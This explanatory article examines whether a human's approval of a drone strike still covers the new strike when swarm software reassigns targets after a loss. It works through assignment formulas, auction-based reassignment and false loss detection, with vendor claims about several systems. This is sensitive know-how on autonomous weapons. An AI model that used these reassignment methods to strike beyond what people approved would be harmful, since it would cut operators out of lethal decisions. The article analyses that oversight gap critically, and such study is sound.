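# Whether human approval of a strike still holds when a drone swarm reassigns the target after losses

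## What happens to an approved strike when its drone is lost

When the enemy shoots down one of a group of armed drones, software can divide the group's targets again among the remaining drones. A person has normally approved the strikes beforehand, based on a particular assignment of drones to targets. If a surviving drone takes over a target, its strike may differ from the approved one in the weapon, the time, the direction of approach and the danger to civilians nearby. Military practice, weapons policy and the law of armed conflict are all relevant to whether the original approval still covers the new strike, though few public documents raise this question explicitly.

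Suppose an operator has three drones in the air and has found three targets: an air-defence radar, a missile launcher and a supply truck. The operator approves drone 1 against the radar, drone 2 against the launcher and drone 3 against the truck. A gun crew shoots down drone 1 before it reaches the radar. The software then redirects drone 3 from the truck to the radar, because the radar matters more to the attacker. Drone 3 has farther to fly, so it will arrive some minutes later than drone 1 would have, from another side and perhaps with a different warhead. The operator approved a strike on the radar and a strike by drone 3, but never explicitly approved a strike on the radar by drone 3.

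### The drones and the approval

The three drones might be reusable aircraft that drop bombs. They might also be loitering munitions, which can circle over an area until a target appears and then destroy themselves in hitting it. From the early 1990s, one such weapon, the Israeli Harpy, could detect and attack radar emitters on its own, as Noah Tan recounts in his July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

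The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) acknowledges in *Robotic Swarms*, a 2020 brief, that "swarm" has no agreed definition, and offers a working one: a system of several robots that coordinate their actions to carry out a goal together. Two robots are enough. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, notes that the word can cover anything from a formation in which every machine has its own remote pilot to a collective that organises itself, and uses it only for the second. The second sense matters here because the difficulty arises only where software can redirect a drone. If drone 3 had its own pilot, the pilot would have to turn it towards the radar by hand, and would make a fresh decision in doing so.

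An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target, from commitment to impact or abort. An engagement approval is an authorised person's decision that an engagement may go ahead, with any conditions that person attaches. A pairing is the match of one drone with one target, and a reassignment is a change of pairing that the software makes after a loss. The approval carries over if it covers the reassigned engagement without a new human decision. Otherwise the reassigned engagement, such as drone 3's strike on the radar, needs re-approval, which means that someone must consider it and approve it before the weapon hits.

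A commander holds the authority to approve strikes and may delegate it. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when, where, against whom and how they may use force, often set how senior the approver must be. These rules can be stricter than the law but never looser. An operator might be allowed to approve a strike on a truck on an empty road, while a strike beside an apartment block might need a general's approval. The operator in the example has only delegated authority, so if drone 3's strike on the radar would put many more civilians at risk than drone 1's, it could exceed what the operator is allowed to approve.

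The law of armed conflict, which underlies the rules of engagement, places three duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting) or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require them to do what is feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Losing drone 1 does not change the radar's status as a military objective, but it may change the expected civilian harm, which depends partly on what strikes the radar and when. Hälterlein reports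 widespread doubt that armed forces can develop and use swarms within such principles at all.

### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve an attack before the weapon can carry it out, and a human on the loop, who watches the weapon go through the whole sequence by itself and may stop it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. This includes operator-supervised systems, which let the operator override them. A semi-autonomous system can engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security roughly equates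 semi-autonomous systems with a human in the loop and operator-supervised systems with a human on the loop. These definitions date from 2023, and a White House memorandum has since given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

Just Security points out that the category depends on orders and procedures as well as engineering, so the same machine can fall into either category. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each engagement.

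Officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop, but no such requirement exists, according to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The United States and its allies do require a person in the kill chain "under current rules of engagement", according to To Vima's *AI-powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report of September 2025. Horowitz is writing about standing policy, and the rules of engagement for a given operation can require more than policy does. An approval may therefore exist because a commander wanted one, and in that case what it covers depends first on why the commander wanted it.

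If the commander wants a human in the loop for each engagement, drone 3 has to wait, or carry on to the truck, until the operator answers. If the operator is on the loop instead, drone 3 flies at the radar unless the operator objects in time. The two arrangements may well have the same result while the radio link works. If the link fails, drone 3 does not strike the radar under the first arrangement, but under the second it does and nobody can stop it.

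### Why losses belong to the plan

Militaries that send cheap drones against a defended target expect to lose some of them. Ukraine made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and uses them up fast, according to To Vima. The United States has also turned to cheap drones with LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, a one-way attack drone that its designers reverse-engineered from the Iranian Shahed-136.

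A list of approved pairings between drones and targets soon goes out of date. Suppose each of three drones has a 30 per cent chance of being shot down on the way, independently of the others. All three get through with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so at least one approved pairing fails in roughly two missions out of three. Ten drones with a 10 per cent risk each give almost the same result (0.9 to the tenth power is about 35 per cent). These figures are invented, but with any plausible figures, some loss is normal in a large enough group.

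Designers build swarms to cope with the loss of a drone. When the US Defense Department launched more than 100 small drones from three fighter jets in 2016, it listed "self-healing" among the behaviours they had demonstrated. Serhii Kupriienko, who heads the Ukrainian software company Swarmer, describes a swarm without a leader or a single point of failure. He says in an interview in Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, that if one drone goes down, the others immediately approach from different angles or redistribute the tasks. In *NATO Drones*, Alex Fink, the company's American chief executive, and James Westlake (2026) describe a command centre where software helps to work out which drone is best placed to continue, given its location, payload and chances of survival. These are a manufacturer's accounts of its own product, so they are good evidence of what the company means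 the software to do but weaker evidence of how it behaves under fire.

Jamming may make it impossible to ask the operator for a new approval. An enemy who defends a radar with guns will probably defend it with jammers too, so a drone is most likely to be lost where its link to the operator is weakest. Fink and Westlake warn that once communications begin to fail in contested airspace, there may be little opportunity to correct poor intelligence. The enemy has less chance to interfere with signals between drones that fly close together, so the surviving drones could detect the loss and reassign targets while the operator's screen still shows three drones on course.

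Kupriienko goes further, claiming that an operator can step in when a single drone goes wrong but cannot intervene in a swarm. That looks too strong for small groups. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes drones that fly in a group without satellite navigation and keep secure communications under jamming. Their operator switches between them with one click and takes manual control for the final minutes. These drones carry cargo, but they show that a group can fly through jamming with its operator connected. UNIDIR thought the number of drones in a swarm would most likely make direct control of each one impossible, even without jamming. With three drones and a working link, the operator's main constraint is time.

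### How far swarms are in combat use

In 2020, UNIDIR wrote that military swarms were not yet operational. The first known routine use of swarms in combat became public in September 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had been making such attacks for much of the previous year. One officer said his unit had used Swarmer's software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones; other units had flown as many as eight. In a common attack, a reconnaissance drone and two small bombers target a trench. The operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage once the position is spotted, and the software determines which drone releases bombs and when. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told the newspaper that this fell short of what many would consider a full swarm, which might have hundreds of drones.

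Reports from 2026 show growth in swarm use but no major leap. The head of Ukraine's Defense AI Center told AFP that swarms were in the testing phase, and the deputy commander-in-chief said that existing projects were not large-scale, with mass deployment possible in the coming years. Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?* includes both remarks and Fink's description of two ways Ukrainian forces use Swarmer's systems. In one, the drones fly to an area autonomously and human pilots take over to attack. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones strike autonomously. Only the second allows a reassigned strike that no person has looked at.

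Swarmer reports more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. That total can't be used as a count of swarm strikes, because the software was first used at the front to lay mines, and Kupriienko himself says cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread. The group control that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in November 2026 is for logistics, and one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting it.

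Drones must coordinate to be a swarm, so some other events that get counted as swarming should not be. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone in Iran* (Simkins, 2026) reported on 28 February that American forces had first used LUCAS in combat in strikes on Iran, but cheap drones in large numbers are not a swarm unless they coordinate. Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), but a drone can find its own way without taking over another drone's target.

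In a demonstration on a Maryland farm in August 2026, one button press approved five pairings of a drone with an aim point. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) retells the American news agency's report in Ukrainian. An operator for the company Auterion selected five patches of pixels on the camera image of a tank, lifted a red cover and pressed the button. Five quadcopters carrying chalk instead of explosive then flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each locked on to its own patch.

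### Two simple answers

One answer to the question about drone 3 is that the operator approved the target. On this view, an approval is a judgment that the radar is a military objective, that it is worth using a weapon on, and that the risk to people nearby is acceptable. Which drone carries the warhead matters no more than which shell a gun crew loads. Losing drone 1 did not change the radar, so the approval still holds.

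Kupriienko makes a similar argument when he compares a swarm's task to a "kill box", an area in which drones may look for tanks and strike them. He says whoever assigns the task remains responsible for making sure that no civilians are there, just as with rocket artillery. This view fits the Ukrainian trench attacks, because the operator names a zone rather than a particular drone, so losing a drone doesn't change any approved pairing. It fits the three-drone case less well, because the operator did approve pairings. If approval is only a finding about the target, it also has no time limit. Taken literally, it would cover a strike on the radar the next morning, after a family had taken shelter in the hut beside it.

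The other view is that the operator never approved that strike. On this view, an approval permits a single strike, based on the warhead, the direction of attack, the time and the forecast of harm to civilians. A strike by drone 3 involves different facts, which the operator has not weighed. The scene that Fink and Westlake describe gives this view some support, because their operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage when the drones are already in flight and sending back pictures. An approval given at that point could easily apply only to what one drone is about to do.

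But no strike goes exactly to plan. If drone 1 had survived, it might have arrived forty seconds late or flown around a hill to avoid the gun crew, and hardly anyone would say that the strike then needed a new approval. Anyone who gives the second answer has to explain why switching to drone 3 is a bigger change than a delay or a detour.

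## How a swarm reassigns targets after a loss

When a swarm loses a drone, the software may recalculate the whole plan instead of just filling the gap. A reassignment can therefore affect every strike in the group, including those of drones that nobody has shot at, whereas a delay or detour affects only one drone's strike.

### From a missing signal to new pairings

Reassignment takes four steps. First, the software registers a loss. It may have direct evidence, such as a last message reporting damage or another drone's picture of the wreck. Otherwise it relies on the short status messages that drones in a group send each other at regular intervals, and treats a drone as lost after a certain number of missed messages. Second, the surviving drones share information such as their position, remaining battery or fuel, munitions and the targets they can see. Third, the software works out again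 which drone should take which target, with one drone fewer. Fourth, the new pairings take effect, and each drone with a new target turns towards it.

The best time to consult the operator is between the third and fourth steps, when the proposal is complete but no drone has turned yet. If the software prompts the operator as soon as drone 1 stops transmitting, the operator can help judge whether it is really down, but nobody knows yet which pairings will change. If the prompt comes when a surviving drone is already diving at the radar, the operator can do little except abort.

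Even when asked at the best moment, the operator may struggle to answer well. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, warns that people who supervise autonomous machines find it especially hard to take closer control in an emergency. They need time to work out the system's state and what has gone wrong, and without it they may make a rushed, bad decision. An operator who has been watching three drones fly themselves would have to take in a loss and a new plan at once, while the surviving drones kept moving.

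### Choosing the new pairings

For the third step there is a textbook method, which operations researchers call the weapon-target assignment problem. Each target has a value V. Each combination of a drone and a target has a kill probability p, the chance that the drone destroys that target if sent there, so the drone fails with probability 1 − p. If several drones attack the same target and their chances are independent, the target survives only if all of them fail, and the probability of that is the product of their separate chances of failure. The software picks the pairings that leave the least expected value standing:

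minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

The sum runs over the targets j, and each product runs over the drones i sent to that target. If no drone is sent to a target, the product is 1 and the target's full value survives. Minimising the expected surviving value is the same as maximising the expected value destroyed.

The numbers below are invented. They are the values of the radar, launcher and truck from the earlier example, and each drone's kill probability against each target.

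| Target | Value | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 10 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Launcher | 6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Truck | 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The approved pairings send drone 1 to the radar, drone 2 to the launcher and drone 3 to the truck. The expected value destroyed is 10 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.8 = 17.0 out of a possible 20, the highest for any of the 27 ways to send three drones at three targets.

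Then the gun crew shoots down drone 1. Two drones and three targets leave nine possible plans, of which these four matter most:

| Plan for the survivors | Expected value destroyed | Pairings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 2 to launcher, drone 3 to truck | 8.0 | None |
| Drone 2 to launcher, drone 3 to radar | 7.8 | One |
| Drone 2 to radar, drone 3 to truck | 10.2 | One |
| Drone 2 to radar, drone 3 to launcher | 11.2 | Both |

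With these numbers, moving drone 3 from the truck to the radar, as in the earlier example, is slightly worse than changing nothing, because drone 3 is so weak against the radar. The best plan moves drone 2 from the launcher to the radar and drone 3 from the truck to the launcher, leaving the truck untargeted.

The drone that was shot down kept the target the operator had approved for it until it was lost. Both survivors are now heading for targets other than the ones the operator assigned them, though their new targets are also on the operator's list.

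A designer could make the software change fewer pairings by adding a penalty for each change. Sending drone 2 to the radar and leaving drone 3 on the truck gives 10.2, which is 1.0 lower, but the operator would have one new pairing to consider instead of two. The software would choose that plan if the penalty were between 1.0 and 2.2 per change, and would keep both old pairings if it were higher.

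The values matter as much as the probabilities. If the radar were worth 5 instead of 10, the best new plan would score 7.7 and the survivors would keep their old targets. Whoever sets the values before launch therefore influences which targets the survivors attack after a loss, perhaps without realizing it. The basic formula has no term for civilian harm, though a designer can add one or rule out certain pairings.

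A computer can check every plan for three drones, but ten drones and ten targets have ten billion possible plans. For larger groups, the software normally uses a good plan that it can find quickly rather than searching for the best one. Two programs with the same data may then assign drones to different targets, so an operator approving a strike will find it hard to foresee what the group will do after a loss.

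### A central planner, a lead drone or an auction

Where this calculation runs affects whether anyone can ask a person about the result. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a longer UNIDIR study than the brief mentioned earlier, distinguishes command (the orders people give), control (the algorithms that distribute tasks within the swarm) and coordination (how the drones carry out those tasks together). People deal with the swarm directly only through command, whereas reassignment happens between machines, in the other two layers.

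Verbruggen describes four ways to organise a swarm. One leader can command every drone, orders can pass down through several layers, the drones can divide tasks among themselves by vote or auction, or each drone can react to its neighbours so that a pattern emerges without explicit agreement. In 2019 Verbruggen thought operational military swarms were still a few decades away. The Ukrainian trench attacks have since disproved this for small groups, but the four types still cover the main options.

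A central planner is the easiest arrangement to combine with human approval. One computer holds all the data and produces one plan, and the designer can require an operator's consent before the computer sends out any orders. If the computer is in the command post, it can request approval without a radio link. According to Verbruggen, a centralised swarm soon arrives at a workable plan, and people can more easily work out beforehand how it will behave. But orders take time to reach every drone, and the swarm is in trouble if it loses its leader. If jamming cuts off the planner, drones 2 and 3 never receive the new plan. They carry on to the launcher and the truck, which is militarily wasteful but matches what the operator approved.

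Putting the planner on a lead drone lets the group reassign targets when the link to the ground has failed. The lead drone can still send its plan to the operator and wait for an answer, but someone has to decide beforehand what it should do if none comes. If the enemy shoots down the lead drone, another drone has to take over, and the operator's reply may arrive after the drone that sent the plan is gone. Larger swarms can have several squad leaders, which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give as one way to distribute commands. If each squad leader could reassign targets only within its own squad, that would limit how many approved pairings one loss could disturb.

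In an auction, the drones assign the targets through bids, without a planner. Each drone broadcasts a bid for each target, equal to the expected value its attack would add. After drone 1 is lost, drone 2 bids 7.0 for the radar, 4.8 for the launcher and 1.2 for the truck. Drone 3 bids 3.0, 4.2 and 3.2 for the same targets. The highest bid is 7.0, so drone 2 gets the radar. Drone 3 then bids again. Its bid for the radar falls to 0.9, because drone 2 will probably have destroyed it, so its highest bid is 4.2 for the launcher. The auction finds the best of the nine plans in two rounds, without any computer comparing them all.

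The auction doesn't always find the best plan. If drone 3's kill probability against the radar were 0.69, the best plan would send drone 3 to the radar and drone 2 to the launcher, for a total of 11.7. But drone 2 would still win the radar with a bid of 7.0 against drone 3's 6.9, and the total would be only 11.2.

Consensus methods add rounds of messages in which the drones compare their lists of which drone has which target, until the lists match. The natural time to ask for human approval is when they match, but no single computer oversees the process, and each drone can check its list only against those of drones within communication range. One solution is for every drone to treat its new target as provisional until the operator confirms it. Where assignments emerge from drones reacting to their neighbours, there may be no list to confirm. The operator can set conditions before launch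 or abort the mission, but has no proposed reassignment to approve in between.

Verbruggen writes that decentralised swarms cope best with broken communications but are less predictable. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how individual drones' rules produce the group's behaviour. They still reject the idea that coordination between machines always means a loss of human control, and expect people to direct the swarm as a whole instead of each robot in it. That may work well for approving a mission, but it is less helpful to an operator who approved three particular strikes and wants to know which two are still going ahead.

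Buyers have reasons to prefer decentralised methods anyway. A Pentagon solicitation described by DefenseScoop (2026) calls for software agents that coordinate the roles of robotic systems by themselves, with decentralised control in case one system is put out of action. It also calls for "minimal operator intervention" and "meaningful human command". Decentralised control and minimal intervention favour auctions and similar methods, which have no obvious point at which to pause for human approval. A commander could still meet the requirement for human command by setting firm limits before launch, if that counts as meaningful.

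### When the silent drone is still flying

A drone that has stopped sending messages may have crashed, or a jammer or a hill may have blocked its signal. Suppose drone 1 is silent but still on its way to the radar. If the other drones adopt the new plan, drones 1 and 2 both attack the radar, drone 3 attacks the launcher and nothing attacks the truck. Reacting to this false alarm reduces the expected value destroyed by 3.1, from 17.0 if every drone had stayed on course to 13.9. Failing to react to a real loss reduces it by 3.2, from 11.2 to 8.0.

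The two mistakes are almost equally bad, so software that only maximises expected value will reassign the targets once it estimates the chance of a real loss at above about 49 per cent. An operator who had agreed to a second strike on the radar "if drone 1 is lost" would probably expect stronger evidence of the loss than that.

Waiting longer gives better evidence that a drone has been lost. Suppose a drone sends one message a second and jamming blocks 30 per cent of messages at random. The probability that any three consecutive messages all fail is 2.7 per cent, but at least one such gap is almost certain in a five-minute flight. If the software waits for ten missed messages instead, the chance of a false alarm during the flight drops to about 0.1 per cent, but detecting a real loss takes ten seconds. Real jamming can block every message for minutes at a time, and then even a ten-second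 rule will report drones as lost that are still flying.

Lost contact can also trigger reassignment when no drone has been destroyed. Suppose the enemy has shot down nothing, but drone 3 loses contact with the other two. Its software treats drones 1 and 2 as lost and looks for the best target for a single drone. That is the launcher, worth 4.2 to drone 3 against 3.2 for the truck, so drone 3 changes course. Drones 1 and 2 also register a loss and solve the assignment again, but their best plan is to carry on as before. Two drones now attack the launcher and none attacks the truck. A central planner avoids this particular error because a drone that has lost contact with it gets no new orders. Verbruggen notes that in a decentralised swarm each drone's decisions rest on local information. In this example, that information is wrong on both sides of the lost link.

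### Orchestrike

MBDA, a European missile manufacturer, has described a system much like the three-drone example. In the scenario in Shephard Media's *MBDA shows Orchestrike swarming missile system progress at Farnborough*, aircraft fire missiles at an air-defence system, with one missile assigned to a radar, one to a missile battery and one to a hardened shelter. Each target has a priority, and if the missile assigned to the top-priority target cannot complete its mission, another takes over that target. This avoids having to launch a new salvo, according to Aviation Week's *MBDA Advancing Collaborative Technologies For Future Weapons*.

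A rule that some missile must replace the one lost against the top target is simpler than the textbook formula, but it doesn't specify which missile. In the worked example, the result could be 7.8, 10.2 or 11.2, depending on which one is chosen. An MBDA representative told Janes, the defence publisher, that Orchestrike uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, and that the intelligence is on the weapon, not the aircraft. Such a network might never calculate the formula explicitly, so a pilot who had to confirm a change might see the new pairing without any figures showing why it was better than the old one.

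The MBDA representative who spoke to Janes said there was always a human in the loop, because a datalink connects the missiles to the pilot. In its July 2024 press release, reprinted in ASDNews' *Orchestrike* (2024), the company promises that the missiles will only ever operate within the boundaries of operator input. The pilot could be consulted about each change over the datalink, or the missiles could change targets within boundaries set in advance without the pilot being consulted. MBDA does not specify in the press release whether the pilot has to confirm a new target before the missile turns toward it.

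The timing suggests that some targets will be reassigned without the pilot approving the change. MBDA's spokesman Greg Nunn indicated to Hill (2024), in *Orchestrike AI unveiled for the first time on SPEAR cruise missile*, that the missiles can reallocate targets as late as about 20 seconds before impact. At 250 metres a second, an assumed but plausible speed for a small jet-powered missile, that is 5 kilometres from the target. In those 20 seconds the pilot would have to notice the request, understand it and answer, and the missile would still need time to turn. An F-35 can carry eight of these missiles internally, so there could be several such requests in one attack. A late change is therefore more likely to rely on limits the pilot accepted earlier.

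So far the evidence for Orchestrike comes from simulation. MBDA presented "automatic target reallocation" in a simulated raid in June 2023, and the 2024 version used real missile software and datalink hardware in a simulator. SPEAR, the first missile meant to carry Orchestrike, was still in development in July 2026. MBDA told Janes that month that it hoped to have the missile certified for integration onto British F-35Bs by the end of the year so that full testing could begin.

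### Hivemind

The American company Shield AI has flown its Hivemind software on real aircraft, but it has not documented reassignment after a loss. Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* describes tests in which a V-BAT reconnaissance drone worked with several Hornets, multi-role drones made by the European company Destinus. The V-BAT relayed communications and sent new target information. A Hornet used this information to plan a low-level route to a new target location in flight, accounting for threats that appeared on the way, without anyone editing its waypoints. Hivemind also coordinated the timing so that several Hornets could approach operator-defined targets from different directions.

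A drone that can change course in flight has most of what it needs for the fourth step of a reassignment. But the Hornet did so because it received an update, not because the group had lost another Hornet and divided its targets again.

InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Hivemind redistributed targets among the drones in the air without human intervention. The article relies on another Ukrainian outlet, which cites Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*. Defence Blog describes only adaptation to "in-flight mission updates", and Shield AI's account doesn't mention redistribution either, so the claim may have been exaggerated as outlets repeated it.

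Shield AI (2026) reported in June that the decision to engage stayed with the operator. In the final phase, at Segovia in Spain, the Hornet made its terminal manoeuvre on the operator's command. Requiring a command before every drone's final dive would deal with most reassignments, because the operator could consider the drone's current target at that point, however many times the software had changed the pairing. However, this requires a working link at the most heavily defended part of the route. Shield AI describes the operators as "on the loop" throughout, but the commanded dive suggests stricter control.

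Shield AI is also adapting Hivemind for LUCAS, the cheap American attack drone. In May, Shield AI (2026) announced a demonstration planned for the autumn in which a single operator would command a swarm. People would control strike decisions, and the software would handle navigation, coordination and execution. Reassignment could count as coordination, because it divides work among drones, or as a strike decision, because it determines which targets are struck.

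In some swarms, software also makes the original pairings of drones with targets. *Auterion demonstrates a multi-manufacturer drone strike under real conditions* (Biggs, 2025) reports that Auterion flew eight small attack drones of a normally piloted type and two fixed-wing drones as one formation in 2025. Human operators set the target, and Auterion's Nemyx software handled timing and target allocation. An operator who didn't choose the original pairings has less reason to object when the software changes them.

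Newdick (2026) writes in *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* that AI can keep a swarm at near-perfect combat efficiency even when it loses members. That may be true of a swarm with spare drones. In the worked example, losing drone 1 lowers expected value by 9.0, and reassignment recovers only 3.2 of that because the two remaining drones cannot do the work of three.

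Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, compared the human decision to the launch of a cruise missile in an interview with Newdick. A person decides to use lethal force, and the AI then helps to ensure that "that decision gets fulfilled". The comparison works for a single missile that has to route around a new threat. But after drone 1 is lost, only two drones remain to carry out the operator's three decisions, so the software also chooses which decision to abandon.

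## What a person approves: a pairing, a target, a group or an area

Whether an approval still holds after a reassignment depends first on what the operator approved. In the example, the operator made three decisions, each matching one drone with one target. If the operator had approved the same attack in broader terms, the software could have sent drone 2 to the radar without going beyond the approval.

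### Four objects of approval

Suppose the radar and the launcher belong to the same air-defence battery. After the gun crew shoots down drone 1, the software adopts the best plan from the worked example, which sends drone 2 to the radar and drone 3 to the launcher. The operator could have approved a pairing of drone and target, a target, a group or an area, and only approval of a pairing rules out the new plan by its wording alone.

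| Object of approval | Possible wording | What the approver knows | Does the wording cover the new plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pairing | "Drone 1 may strike the radar", and likewise for the other two | The target, the warhead, the planned route and the rough time | No, neither strike |
| A target | "Any of the three drones may strike the radar", and likewise for the other two | The target and the drones that might strike it, but not which one will | Yes, both strikes |
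| A specific target group | "The drones may strike the vehicles of that battery" | The group and its location, but perhaps not every vehicle in it | Yes, because both vehicles belong to the battery |
| A type of target in an area and time | "The drones may strike air-defence vehicles in the valley until 15:00" | The map, the hours and the likely presence of civilians, but perhaps not whether any target is there | Yes, if both strikes happen in the valley before 15:00 |

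Leaving the truck alone breaches none of these approvals, since an approval allows a strike without requiring it.

An operator who approves a pairing can know the most about the strike. The operator can check drone 1's warhead and route, and ask who will be near the radar when the drone arrives. But the approval doesn't cover a strike on the radar by drone 2, even if the two drones are identical. It also doesn't cover a strike on the launcher by drone 3, because the operator approved that target only for drone 2.

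Approving three targets for any of three drones allows nine possible strikes. The operator could check all nine in advance, or only the most dangerous drone for each target. Checking stays manageable in larger groups, since ten drones and ten targets allow only a hundred possible strikes. Approval of a target can therefore be well informed, but its wording doesn't show whether anyone checked the possible strikes.

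In US policy, a specific target group is a discrete group, such as one particular tank formation. Someone who approves a strike on such a group has selected the group but may not have looked at each vehicle in it. The software can then change which vehicle is attacked as well as which drone attacks it. If drone 2 finds that the radar has driven away, it may attack a command vehicle that the operator never saw on the screen. The wording covers that strike if the command vehicle belongs to the battery, but that may be hard to tell when another unit is passing through.

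When an operator approves an area, there may be no pairings of drones and targets for a loss to disrupt. The operator may have given the approval before anyone found a target, and losing drone 1 leaves fewer drones to search the valley. A reassigned strike breaks the terms of the approval only if it happens in the wrong place, at the wrong time or against the wrong type of object. The operator mostly knows about the valley, such as which roads civilians use and whether the village is empty.

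An approval can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. The area approval in the table expires at 15:00, but the pairing approval has no time limit. If drone 1 circled for hours before attacking, the pairing approval would still be in force at dusk.

### One strike or an open target

If the operator's screen shows "strike on the radar approved", the message could mean that the drones may carry out one engagement, which uses up the approval. It could also mean that any of the drones may attack the radar until someone withdraws the approval.

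The first reading is also ambiguous, because one engagement could mean one attempt or one hit. Drone 1 has made an attempt and hit nothing, so the permission has ended if the operator permitted one attempt, but is still unused if the operator permitted one hit. Elsewhere on the screen, a line joining drone 1 to the radar would suggest that the operator approved a pairing, whereas a box around the radar would suggest a target.

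How the approval is read affects how many strikes may follow. In the worked example, drone 2 has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the radar and drone 3 has a 30 per cent chance. If the approval allows both drones to attack the radar, drone 3 can follow if drone 2 fails. The overall chance of success then rises from 70 to 79 per cent, and the expected number of attempts rises from 1 to 1.3. If each attempt carries the same risk to a family in the hut nearby, the expected harm is 30 per cent higher than for a single attempt.

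The easiest case is a surviving drone of the same model that arrives seconds after drone 1 would have. The open-target reading and a permission for one hit both cover it, but a permission for one attempt does not. This strict reading seems pedantic, because hardly anything the operator could have weighed has changed. However, if drone 1 is silent but still flying, it prevents a second strike on the radar that the operator may not have meant to allow.

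The case is harder if the surviving drone has a larger warhead. The words on the screen don't mention warheads, so both the open-target reading and a permission for one hit cover this drone, but the operator may not have had its warhead in mind. A collateral damage estimate is a forecast, made before a strike, of harm to civilians and civilian objects near the target. If the estimate assumed the largest warhead in the group, the operator had already accepted the risk from this one. If it assumed drone 1's warhead, the operator accepted a smaller risk than the family in the hut now faces, so the wording covers more than the operator decided.

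The surviving drone may also find the radar already burning. A one-way attack drone stops transmitting whether it hits its target or is shot down, so software that counts missed messages can record a success as a loss. If the operator approved one hit, drone 1 has used that approval. If the operator approved the radar as an open target, drone 2 may still strike it, even though a second strike might gain little and people may have gathered to fight the fire. But a burning radar may still work, and a commander might well want to hit it again. A person or software has to judge the damage, and under the open-target reading that judgement also determines when the approval ends.

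If the surviving drone finds a second radar beside the first, neither reading of the approval covers a strike on the second, because "the radar" refers to one object, however many drones may attack it. To strike the second radar, the drones would need an approval for a group that includes it or for radars in that area. In practice, a survivor approaching from another side may not be able to identify which radar the operator meant.

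### Auterion's aim points and targets

In Auterion's Maryland demonstration, the button press approved five pairings of drones with aim points, but all five points were on the same tank, so the operator in effect approved one target. If one drone had crashed in the last 200 metres and another had taken over its aim point, the second drone would still have hit that tank, perhaps a metre or two from the point the operator had given it. The operator would have had little reason to object and, assuming the drones flew at 20 metres a second, at most ten seconds to do so. No public account describes what the software would have done about the missing drone's aim point.

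A live-fire test in Florida in January 2026 was closer to the three-drone example. Auterion (2026) announced that one operator had commanded three drones, which destroyed three separate targets. All three drones evidently reached their targets, so the test did not show what happens to a target when its drone fails. The military's role is also unclear. Service members observed the operation according to Auterion's announcement, but conducted it according to the version in Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026).

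Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, explains in *Stronger together* (2026) that the company's Nemyx software lets drones attack targets in priority order, and that if the swarm loses one drone, another automatically takes over its target. According to InternetUA, Meier has also said that, for now, a human commander always checks a target that AI has found and selected before allowing a drone to strike it. The two statements are consistent if the commander approves the target and leaves the choice of drone open. If the commander approved each pairing of drone and target, every takeover would need another check and would hardly be automatic.

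This description comes from the maker, and no public test has shown Nemyx handling the loss of a drone. *Stronger together* suggested in March that the capability might already be in use in Ukraine. That now looks unlikely, because InternetUA reported in August that drones with Auterion's technology operated autonomously there, but one at a time.

Russia's V2U attack drones take over targets in a cruder way. Their wings are different colours to mark the order of attack, and if the second drone sees the first one miss, it attacks the same target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up in the order and take the drones following it along, according to *Stronger together*. Approval of a list of targets would still hold after this mistake if every drone attacked something on the list, but approval of specific pairings could fail for several drones at once.

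### Swarmer's search area and strike order

"You set the target and the drones do the rest" is the best-known description of Swarmer's software. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* and DroneXL (2025) attribute the remark to Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive. *Drone Swarms Go to War* attributes a nearly identical sentence to a Ukrainian officer whose unit uses the software. All three rely on the Wall Street Journal's report. The attribution matters a little because an officer would be describing experience with the software, while a chief executive would be describing the company's product. Taken literally, the remark means that a person approves a target and any drone in the group may strike it.

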